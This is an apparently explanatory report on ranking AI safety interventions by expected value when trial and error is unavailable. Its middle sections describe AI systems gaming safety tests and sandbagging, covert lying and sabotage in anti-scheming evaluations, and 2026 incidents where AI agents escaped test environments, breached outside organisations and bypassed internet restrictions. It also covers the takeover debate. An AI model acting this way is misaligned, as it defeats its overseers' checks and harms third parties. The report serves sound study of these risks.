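# Comparing AI safety interventions by expected value when trial and error is unavailable

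## What is being compared, and what does expected value measure?

Comparing AI safety interventions by expected value means estimating, before anyone can observe the results, how much each use of money or effort would lower the chance that advanced AI ends in disaster. Typically, a funder makes the decision. Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars and can pay for a public campaign about the dangers, a group of researchers who work on making AI systems safe, or work on limits to AI development. The sum is realistic, since Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement would spend that amount on coverage of AI.

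Researchers face a similar choice with their careers, as do economists when they advise governments on how much to spend. In this field the practice dates from about 2009, when Anna Salamon presented a back-of-the-envelope calculation at that year's Singularity Summit (covered by The New Atlantis). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a wider change in the 2000s, when thinking about AI risk moved from speculative futurism towards the tools of decision theory. Much more money now depends on the answer. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the seven co-founders of the AI developer Anthropic have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market debut, though how much of that will go to AI safety is unknown.

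### The risk, and three ways to reduce it

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By Karnofsky's more concrete tests, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that sets off such a transition, or if it could perform, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons would also qualify if it drove a change of that size. Transformative AI doesn't need a humanlike mind, and it doesn't need to outperform people at everything. The threshold is still very high, since Karnofsky counts only two such transitions in the past ten thousand years. Muehlhauser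 (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which also counts futures where humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irremediably bad form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins it. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change, so a limit on AI that nobody could ever lift might itself count as an existential catastrophe. Philosophers have not settled on one definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value.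 Two analysts who quote a "probability of existential catastrophe" may therefore be estimating different things.

An intervention, in what follows, is a deliberate use of money, labour or authority to change how the arrival of transformative AI goes.

Awareness-raising is work meant to change what the public, experts or officials believe about AI risk. For example, on 3 October 2026 the Team Human campaign, supported by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, enlisted online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers. The creators asked their audiences to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center plans to deliver the signatures to legislators.

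A research organisation produces safety or strategy research, or trains the people who do. Redwood Research is one example. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and that it investigated how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Containment covers measures that limit what an AI system can reach, how powerful a system anyone may build, or how fast development proceeds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, somewhat less than was used to train several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>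 would need approval and monitoring, and large clusters of AI chips could operate only in monitored facilities.

Ten million dollars spent on a treaty would pay for drafting, research on verification, and meetings with officials, not for the treaty itself. Its effect is the change in the chance that governments adopt limits, multiplied by what those limits would achieve. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The categories also overlap. Team Human raises awareness, but it asks for a slowdown, so its success would be containment. This report sorts interventions by what the money directly pays for.

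### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take an invented case with two outcomes: a medical project has a one-in-four chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0 = 25 lives.

A rival project that would certainly save 20 lives has an expected value of 20, so it ranks below the gamble, whose expected value is 25. The gamble will most likely achieve nothing, and it can never save exactly 25 people. Its expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A funder who backed many such gambles would save about 25 lives per project.

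The simplest model of AI risk has two outcomes as well, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Call the probability of catastrophe *P*<sub>0</sub> without the intervention and *P*<sub>1</sub> with it. Let *V* be the value at stake, meaning how much better the future is if the catastrophe does not happen, and let *C* be the cost. If a future with the catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>) × *V* without the intervention and (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>) × *V* with it. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the cost gives the benefit per dollar:

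(*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>) × *V* / *C*

Changes in the probability of catastrophe are usually small, so people who work with this formula measure them in basis points. A basis point is an absolute change of one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. If a $10 million grant lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent (invented figures), the cost would be $10 million per basis point.

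Because the reduction is absolute, its size depends on the initial risk. Cutting a 10 percent risk by one hundredth lowers it by ten basis points, while the same proportional cut to a 1 percent risk lowers it by one. An estimate such as "this would reduce the risk by 1 percent" is therefore ambiguous until its author says whether the reduction is absolute or proportional and how large the initial risk was. The estimate also needs a time period. If a measure only delays a catastrophe from 2035 to 2045, it lowers the probability for the 2030s but not for the century.

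### Counterfactual effect and the next dollar

The difference *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub> is the counterfactual effect on risk, which compares what happens with the intervention to what would have happened without it. Without the intervention, other people would usually still have acted. If the foundation funds a research group that another donor would have funded anyway, the group's work takes place in both scenarios, and the foundation's effect is whatever the other donor does with the money that donor saves. Similarly, the effect of a researcher's career choice depends partly on who would otherwise have taken the job.

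Adding up counterfactual effects can count the same result more than once when several people were needed to produce it. If a funder and a research team together lower the risk by one basis point, and neither could have done anything alone, then each can truthfully claim a counterfactual effect of one basis point, and the claims add up to two. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging each participant's added contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here each would get half a basis point. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, regards exact Shapley values as unattainable for existential risk because computing them would require many alternative worlds. His rough substitute is to scale an estimate down according to how many people or steps the result needed.

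A funder who knows what an organisation has achieved may still not know what a further grant would do. Average cost-effectiveness is the total benefit divided by the total spending, while marginal cost-effectiveness is the benefit of the next dollar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research organisation has spent $20 million and lowered the risk by four basis points, at an average cost of $5 million per basis point. If it has already hired the best people it could find, another $10 million might lower the risk by only one more basis point. The foundation should then compare that cost of $10 million per basis point with its other options. Marginal cost-effectiveness can also be higher than the average, for example when a campaign accomplishes very little until it is large enough for legislators to notice.

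Published estimates often give an average because the total is easier to think about. NunoSempere values safety research by dividing the whole field's reduction in risk by the field's cost, because one researcher's share would be too small to picture. He points out that a threshold based on such research changes with the funding available. If another billionaire funded every plausible project in technical safety, safety research would no longer be available at the old price.

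### When the value at stake cancels

Suppose the foundation is choosing between a campaign *A* and a research group *B*, and both would reduce the probability of the same catastrophe. Write Δ for each option's reduction in probability. The ratio of their benefits per dollar is

(Δ<sub>A</sub> × *V* / *C*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (Δ<sub>B</sub> × *V* / *C*<sub>B</sub>) = (Δ<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (Δ<sub>B</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub>)

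and *V* has dropped out. The better option is simply the one with the cheaper basis point. This is a great relief, because estimates of *V* are all over the place. Bostrom puts the future at 10<sup>16</sup> human lives if people stay on Earth for another billion years, and at 10<sup>52</sup> or more if minds can run on computers and civilisation spreads through space. Somebody who accepts the larger figure and somebody who cares only about the roughly eight billion people now alive can still agree on whether to fund the campaign or the research.

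NunoSempere suspects that confusing what something is worth with what one should pay for it has inflated valuations of work on existential risk. He gives the example of headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and peace of mind, but paying that much would be foolish because excellent ones cost less than $500. He cites a figure attributed to Open Philanthropy of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduced. As he reads it, that is the price at which reducing existential risk would still beat spending on global health. A funder who has already decided to work on existential risk should look for far cheaper ways to reduce it.

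The cancellation depends on both options addressing the same loss. If a research project makes extinction less likely and a policy project makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, reducing each risk by one basis point is equally valuable only to someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

*V* matters again when the alternative is a different cause. At $5,000 per life saved, the rough figure NunoSempere uses for the best global health charities, $10 million saves 2,000 people. Suppose the same money spent on AI safety lowers the risk by a thousandth of a basis point, an invented figure. In expectation, that saves 800 lives if we count only the eight billion people now alive, which is fewer than the health charities save, but a billion lives if we count 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

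Governments have a comparison of this kind to make, since whatever they spend on AI safety their citizens cannot consume. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works it through for people already alive. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they weigh safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones's rule of thumb for spending on risk reduction, as a ratio to consumption, multiplies three factors:

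- the responsiveness of the risk to spending, which he puts at 0.01 or more (1 percent more spending cuts the risk by at least 0.01 percent of itself);
- the size of the risk, for which he takes 1 percent;
- the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption.

The product is 1.8 percent. The last factor includes the value at stake, which does not cancel out because it is being compared with consumption. But a large value at stake does not justify ineffective spending. Gilson (2026) reports that in about a third of Jones's ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money did not reduce it.

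Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation, and Shulman and Thornley defend that choice for governments. They point out that an argument that rests on the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot demand. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

*V* also matters when a measure has large costs of its own. If *K* is the harm it does besides the money spent, in the same units as *V*, the formula becomes

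((*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>) × *V* − *K*) / *C*

and *V* no longer cancels. Containment is the obvious case. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits of AI, costs to industry and financial markets, and some added risk of authoritarian rule among the drawbacks of their own treaty. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses a different cost. Some 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might produce the medicine to save many of them, so delay has victims too.

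Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 basis points and postpones treatments that would have prevented half of that year's deaths (both figures are invented). About 31 million people die because of the delay. Counting only people now alive, the lower risk saves 16 million lives in expectation, so the delay does more harm than good. If the reduction were 100 basis points, it would save 80 million, and the delay would do more good than harm. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are also at stake, even the 20-basis-point reduction saves 20 trillion lives in expectation, far more than the 31 million lost. A funder who pays for advocacy has only a small chance of bringing about the delay, but that chance scales the benefit and the harm equally, so it doesn't change which is larger.

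Two models of whether to build such AI at all give very different answers. Bostrom compares 40 remaining years of life without it to about 1,400 with it. On those numbers, launching at once raises the life expectancy of existing people as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where a hypothetical planner weighs extinction against economic gains, the tolerable one-off risk is below 0.28 percent. In a forum posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that the paper behind his figure leaves out other important factors, and he sets aside the calculation that would include future generations.

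## Why can trial and error not settle the question, and what can still be tested?

Most fields that compare ways of preventing harm do so by trying them. Doctors give one group of patients a drug and another a placebo. Engineers study the wreck of an aircraft and change the next design. A foundation choosing between a campaign, a research group and limits on AI can use neither method for the outcome it cares about most. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave an early explanation of why these methods are unavailable.

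People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and wars because these happened many times and left survivors, who changed their habits and institutions. Bostrom calls this the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. It cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn, or for a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because the survivors could not use the lesson. He concludes that societies need to foresee kinds of disaster that have never occurred and pay to prevent them. He also suspects that fear is a poor guide to these risks, since nobody has witnessed such a disaster.

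Bostrom's first man-made example of an existential risk is the atomic bomb test of 1945. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and setting off the bomb would answer the question only by running the risk. Physicists now know that it could not have happened. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people had to decide on what they knew then, which left some probability of disaster. The probabilities *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> in an expected-value estimate are likewise someone's best judgement on present knowledge, and later knowledge may show that the danger was never there.

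### Four separate obstacles

Writers who say that trial and error fails for AI risk often treat four problems as one. Separating them helps because some would remain even if AI could never kill everyone, and because money can reduce only some of them.

**A catastrophe happens at most once**, as Bostrom points out, and this also limits what we can learn from surviving. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk this century at 10 percent, another puts it at 50 percent, and the century ends safely. The safe ending was 1.8 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second (0.9 against 0.5), which is weak evidence for the lower figure. If everyone had died, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. So when the catastrophe is extinction, the record can only move opinion towards the lower estimate.

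**There is only one world, so there is no control group.** A counterfactual effect is the difference between two histories, and only one of them happens. In a drug trial, the placebo group stands in for the missing history. An experimenter who wanted to detect a fall in risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent in the same way would need about 140 million worlds with the grant and as many without it, at the usual statistical settings (a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect). Even a fall from 10 percent to 9 percent would take about 13,500 of each. The same problem applies to events that aren't fatal, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without its arms treaties to see what they prevented.

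**Results come too late to guide the choice.** A funder has to decide this year, but a student the grant supports may not do her best work until 2033. A treaty may matter only when somebody is close to building the system it forbids. Even if we could test interventions on copies of our world, the results would still come too late if those copies ran at the same speed as ours. Slower AI development would help by leaving more time for results to come in.

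**Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.** Much technical safety research consists of experiments on current models, which researchers can repeat, compare with a control and finish in weeks. But they can't check whether a method that works on a current model will work on a much more capable one. Better research could reduce this uncertainty, though it can't supply a second world to use as a control. Most of the dispute among specialists is about how well results from current models will carry over.

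### Why stronger systems may behave differently

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion. Carlsmith gives three reasons why such systems may be harder to make safe than aircraft, which engineers eventually learned to make safe. Developers may therefore be able to build such a system before they know how to make it safe.

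One difficulty Carlsmith names is barriers to understanding. Engineers know the physics of each part of a bridge, so they can predict how it will behave under untested loads. Developers of modern AI run a training process that searches for whatever internal settings score well, and they understand the result poorly. In an example Carlsmith borrows, a system trained on mazes where every exit has a green arrow beside it may learn to find either exits or green arrows, and its scores will be the same in both cases until someone moves an arrow. Researchers are getting better at reading the internals of these systems, but companies can train and sell larger ones without waiting for that research. Carlsmith leaves open how much this matters, because nobody has worked out how much of the safety of older technologies came from understanding and how much from experiment.

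The second reason is that safety testing can be adversarial. If a system has goals that its developers would object to, and its model of the world includes that passing a safety test leads to release, then passing serves those goals, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. Reactors and rockets do not pose this problem, and the nearest parallel is computer security.

A crude version of this has occurred in simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating too fast, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and to replicate quickly outside it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make the test harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of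 the time, so some of them passed the test. Selection was enough to produce this result without any organism intending it.

Carlsmith's remaining reason, the stakes of error, is Bostrom's argument applied to a single machine. A crashed plane does no further damage, but a system that seeks power and can copy itself might become harder to stop the longer it ran, like an engineered virus that has escaped a laboratory. Aviation reached its present safety after many crashes, and the builders of such a system would need to meet a much higher safety standard without similar failures to learn from.

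Some evidence suggests that tests are already becoming harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes work with OpenAI on two models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers trained both to apply written rules against deception, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

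But the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated. The rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent in o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent in o4-mini. A further experiment on o3 showed that such reasoning lowers the rate of covert actions, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognizing the test. These mentions are too rare to explain most of the drop. Unstated awareness might explain more of it, but the counts don't include it.

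The more worrying result came from a separate experimental run in which OpenAI trained a model for capability, without safety training. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. This is one run, and Apollo Research adds that models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly and sometimes misbehaved after guessing right. If the pattern is general, behavioural tests become less informative as models become more capable, which is when a funder would most want to rely on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, but that researchers can still study it directly in current models.

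### The "only one try" dispute

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue from the gap between weak and strong AI systems that disaster is nearly certain. Yudkowsky had stated the core of the argument in *AGI Ruin*: "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." The argument divides history into two periods. In the first period, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, so developers can watch their methods fail and improve them. In the second, a system is strong enough to kill everyone, so the methods have to work the first time, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

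Space probes give a milder example of one-try engineering. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992. Contact ended three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. If they were right, the fault depended on conditions that the probe met on its only flight.

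Gradualists, who expect AI to improve in steps small enough to learn from, accept that some system will be the first truly dangerous one, but they think earlier systems can provide useful practice. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom a commenter quotes beneath *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects a good deal of feedback about what works, and he expects ordinary research and development to use it. On this view, AI systems will attempt clumsy deception and cause repairable damage before any can deceive people well or cause irreparable damage. Each early failure would show developers what to fix and give governments a reason to act.

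*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also objects that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that failed but leaves out those that worked. That selection makes sense only if there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer replies that experience with AI so far doesn't look like that. This reply is weaker than it seems, because people on the lower rungs would have the same experience whether or not the top one explodes.

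If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can check a method on the system they have and extend it a short way. They still have to generalise from Before to After, but in smaller steps. As one commenter on the review argues, moving continuously between the two "does not change the need to generalize across them." The gradual approach fails if a small rise in capability brings a large change in behaviour, for instance when a system first becomes able to succeed at something it previously had no reason to attempt. Nobody knows whether there is such a point. The reviewer for Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions that the book leaves open. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the probability of more than 98 percent that it attributes to Yudkowsky.

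A funder can include this disagreement in an estimate as the probability that a safety method that works now will still work when it matters. Someone who puts that probability at 50 percent values the same research ten times as highly as someone who puts it at 5 percent (both figures are invented), even if they agree on every experimental result.

### Wildavsky's objection

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the search for safety in advance often makes people less safe. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, which would have ruled out the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and people find the faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Refusing a technology also carries a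 risk, because it leaves in place old dangers that the technology might have reduced. Wildavsky also warned against adding extra caution to a finished risk assessment. The assessment already weighs how bad each outcome would be, so an analyst who then adds "let's be conservative" has only restored the policy he wanted at the start.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) made this into a general theory with two strategies: anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they occur, and resilience, which means recovering from them and learning. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky prefers anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, preventive measures may do more harm than good and use up resources needed for recovery. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" says that a whole system stays stable because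 its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a market survives when some firms go bankrupt, and the remaining firms do better. Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* highlights the argument that societies that took risks grew rich, and that people in rich societies live longer.

Transformative AI meets neither of Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation, because nobody can predict its dangers well and experts disagree about the remedy. His theory therefore gives reason to oppose treaties and licensing rules, and equal reason to doubt estimates of what they would achieve. Katzman thinks anticipation is difficult or impossible for unfamiliar technologies, and that a general capacity to respond to emergencies may be a better use of resources.

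The rule of sacrifice works only if the whole outlives its parts, but in an existential catastrophe, the failure of one part destroys the whole. Wildavsky knew of this exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, and they say that it would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. The 1979 letter also recommends guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. So Wildavsky and Bostrom are closer than their slogans suggest. They would disagree about which dangers belong in the exception, and Wildavsky worried that if a mere possibility of disaster were enough, everything new would qualify.

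Short also argues that backups make a system safe only if they fail independently, which is doubtful when thousands of AI agents are copies of one model. Short adds that scientists discovered many hazards through deliberate study rather than through people being harmed, and that public health improved partly because governments monitored it before anyone could prove this was necessary.

Wildavsky's case is persuasive for most uses of AI. A company that installs a faulty customer-service system can remove it, and everyone learns from the mistake. His case is much less persuasive for the few systems that might do irreversible damage, which are the ones the foundation's money is meant to address.

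### What happened in 2026

Both sides can cite events from 2026 as evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

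The companies responded. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, began changing its requirements. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is roughly what gradualists predicted. Failures short of catastrophe came first, people noticed them, and the companies gave up time and revenue to correct them.

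The learning was slow, however, and did not prevent another failure. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic's breaches went back to April. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, after the first pause, and that OpenAI paused more of its work. A more capable system might leave less time between the failure and the damage. The organisations that were harmed had also not agreed to take part in the trial, and Short thought Wildavsky treated this kind of unfairness too lightly.

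On balance, the incidents support the claim that lesser failures come first more strongly than the claim that people learn from them in time. The companies learned mainly about confining present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still expect the first truly dangerous system to be different.

### What researchers can test now

The effect of an intervention on the probability of catastrophe is a product of two factors:

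change in risk = (change in something observable) × (effect of that change on the risk)

For a campaign, researchers might measure public support for a law. They can show a video to a random half of a sample, question everyone a month later, and repeat the experiment with a different video. For a research organisation, they might count the people who take jobs in AI safety, or use an adjusted count such as the Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research year. A training programme could admit some of its borderline applicants by lottery and then compare their careers with those of the borderline applicants it turned away.

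Experiments of this kind measure the first factor, while the second remains a matter of judgement. If a trial measures the first factor to within 10 percent and informed people disagree about the second by a factor of 1,000, their estimates of the change in risk will still differ by a factor of about 1,000. A trial can still show that the first factor is near zero, as it is for a campaign that changes nobody's mind or a training programme whose graduates would have found the same jobs anyway. Such an intervention has little effect on risk, whatever one believes about AI. Trials can also rank two campaigns that aim at the same change in opinion, because the second factor is roughly the same for both and cancels when they are compared.

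| Effect of the intervention on | What researchers can do now | What stands in the way of a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI models | Compare treated and untreated copies of a model, many times over | Models may behave differently when they identify a test, and stronger models may differ from weaker ones |
| Opinions | Assign people at random to see a message, then survey them again later | Stated support may fade or never turn into votes |
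| Careers | Follow the people a programme admitted and similar people it rejected | Answers take years, and the jobs might have gone to equally good people |
| Laws | Record which laws pass, and compare places with and without a campaign | Cases are few, and many other groups lobby at the same time |
| Probability of catastrophe | Nothing direct; only estimates that combine the results above with judgement | One world, no repetition, and an outcome that arrives after the decision |

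## What justifies acting on analysis that cannot be checked first?

Nobody can check the foundation's estimate of *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub> before it spends its money, and probably nobody can check it afterwards. People who recommend estimating anyway give three reasons. The foundation has to decide how to spend its money with or without an estimate. Analysis costs little compared with the grants it directs. Physicists and engineers have also had to reason about dangerous things before trying them. Each reason is sound but supports less than people sometimes claim.

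### Refusing to estimate is also a choice

Suppose the foundation finds the numbers too uncertain and gives its $10 million to a research group because that seems sensible. If its aim was to reduce the risk, it has acted as if the research would do at least as much good as the campaign. Suppose the research would lower the risk by one basis point and the law the campaign wants would lower it by 100 (both figures are invented). Choosing the research then makes sense only if the campaign has at most a 1 percent chance of getting the law passed. People who know the legislature can dispute that figure only if someone writes it down. Keeping the money in the bank also depends on estimates, because it is the right choice only if neither option is worth its price or a better one will come along.

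This shows that a choice implies a ranking, but not that working out the numbers will improve the choice, and critics doubt it will. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes one critic's objection that the probabilities in this field are "literally just made up." In the critic's example, giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by about 10<sup>-17</sup>, or by some other tiny amount.

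The complaint about false precision is fair, but a tiny estimate isn't a cautious one. An estimate of 10<sup>-17</sup> per $1,000 implies near-certainty that the work is useless, since at that rate a trillion dollars would lower the risk by one part in a hundred million. Someone who thinks the work has even a 1 percent chance of being useful can't arrive at a number that small.

GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator that makes cost-effectiveness estimates itself, has a narrower objection. It opposes what it calls "explicit expected-value" decision-making, in which a donor multiplies several unreliable figures, argues that the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and then treats it as the program's expected value. The donor may even assume that the charity wastes 75 percent of the money and find that it still looks like the best option. GiveWell argues that even if a rough estimate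 is equally likely to err in either direction, it can deserve much less weight than whatever else the donor knows.

Such estimates may be too rough to support fine distinctions. In a 2014 conversation about existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that a disaster with a 90 percent chance of permanently ending humanity's expansion is 90 times as important as one with a 1 percent chance. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, accepted the arithmetic, but he thought comparing bioterrorism with climate change involved too much guesswork to find differences of that size. He still took both dangers seriously. A funder in his position could act on a thousandfold difference between two options while ignoring a twofold one.

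Waiting for proof also relies on an estimate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so dismissing concern about existential risk requires a very strong case. He criticises a *Nature* editorial for dismissing such concern as fearmongering without making that case.

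Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. A great many speculative dangers would exceed that limit, as Wildavsky feared, and the principle gives no way to rank them. The principle also applies to remedies, so a treaty with a small chance of leading to a permanent world dictatorship needs the same scrutiny as the danger it is meant to prevent.

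### What a study is worth

Anna Salamon's 2009 talk, *How Much It Matters to Know What Matters*, argued that analysis is a bargain. Salamon, who then worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), put the risk from AI at 7 percent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, which gives 490 million lives in expectation. If a study helped people lower the risk by an extra 0.01 percentage points, it would save 700,000 lives in expectation for the price of a few salaries. Her own estimate was about 800 lives per $100 of funding. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high, but she also said the bargain seemed robust.

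The New Atlantis openly mocked the talk in its coverage. Its correspondent complained about the long introduction praising written estimates and asked whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism. The correspondent wrote that such estimates "always have a touch of the absurd about them" and that these seemed especially silly. The talk ended with advice to think "damn hard" about the issue and to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

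Mocking the calculation doesn't refute it, but nobody could check its inputs, and its conclusion favoured the speaker's employer. Salamon later wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated to her, that her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower but still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

The talk inspired an audience member to try the exercise in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, which gave a 20 percent chance to a world where machine intelligence develops quickly and in a conceptually clean way, 60 percent to a slow and messy one, and 20 percent to everything else. Safety work came out about equally valuable in the clean and messy worlds. But the two worlds needed different work, and promoting clean designs by suppressing research on messy ones would make the messy world more dangerous. All the probabilities were guesses,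 but in an hour of working with them the author identified a question worth studying, namely which kind of world this is.

Decision analysts have an exact measure of what a study is worth. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if something is learned before it is made:

value of information = (expected value of choosing after the study) − (expected value of choosing now)

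In this example, which uses invented numbers, a foundation is choosing between two options. Option A is safety research that lowers the risk by 4 units if methods that work on current models also work on much stronger ones, and by 0 if they don't, with even odds. Option B lowers the risk by 1.5 units either way. Without a study, A's expected reduction is 0.5 × 4 = 2 units, which is more than B's, so the foundation should choose A.

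With a perfect study, the foundation would know which case it is in. Half the time it would choose A and get 4, and half the time it would choose B and get 1.5, for an average of 2.75. The study is therefore worth 0.75 units.

Suppose the researchers are right only 80 percent of the time, whether or not the methods carry over. If they report that the methods carry over, there is an 80 percent chance that they are right, and A is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If they report that the methods fail, A is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the foundation switches to B. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is 2.35. If the researchers are right only 60 percent of the time, A is still worth 1.6 after a negative report, which is more than B. The foundation would then choose A whatever they reported, so the study is worth nothing.

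| How often the researchers are right | Best choice after a positive report | Best choice after a negative report | Expected value | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | A, worth 2 | A, worth 2 | 2 | none |
| 60 percent | A, worth 2.4 | A, worth 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 percent | A, worth 3.2 | B, worth 1.5 | 2.35 | 0.35 |
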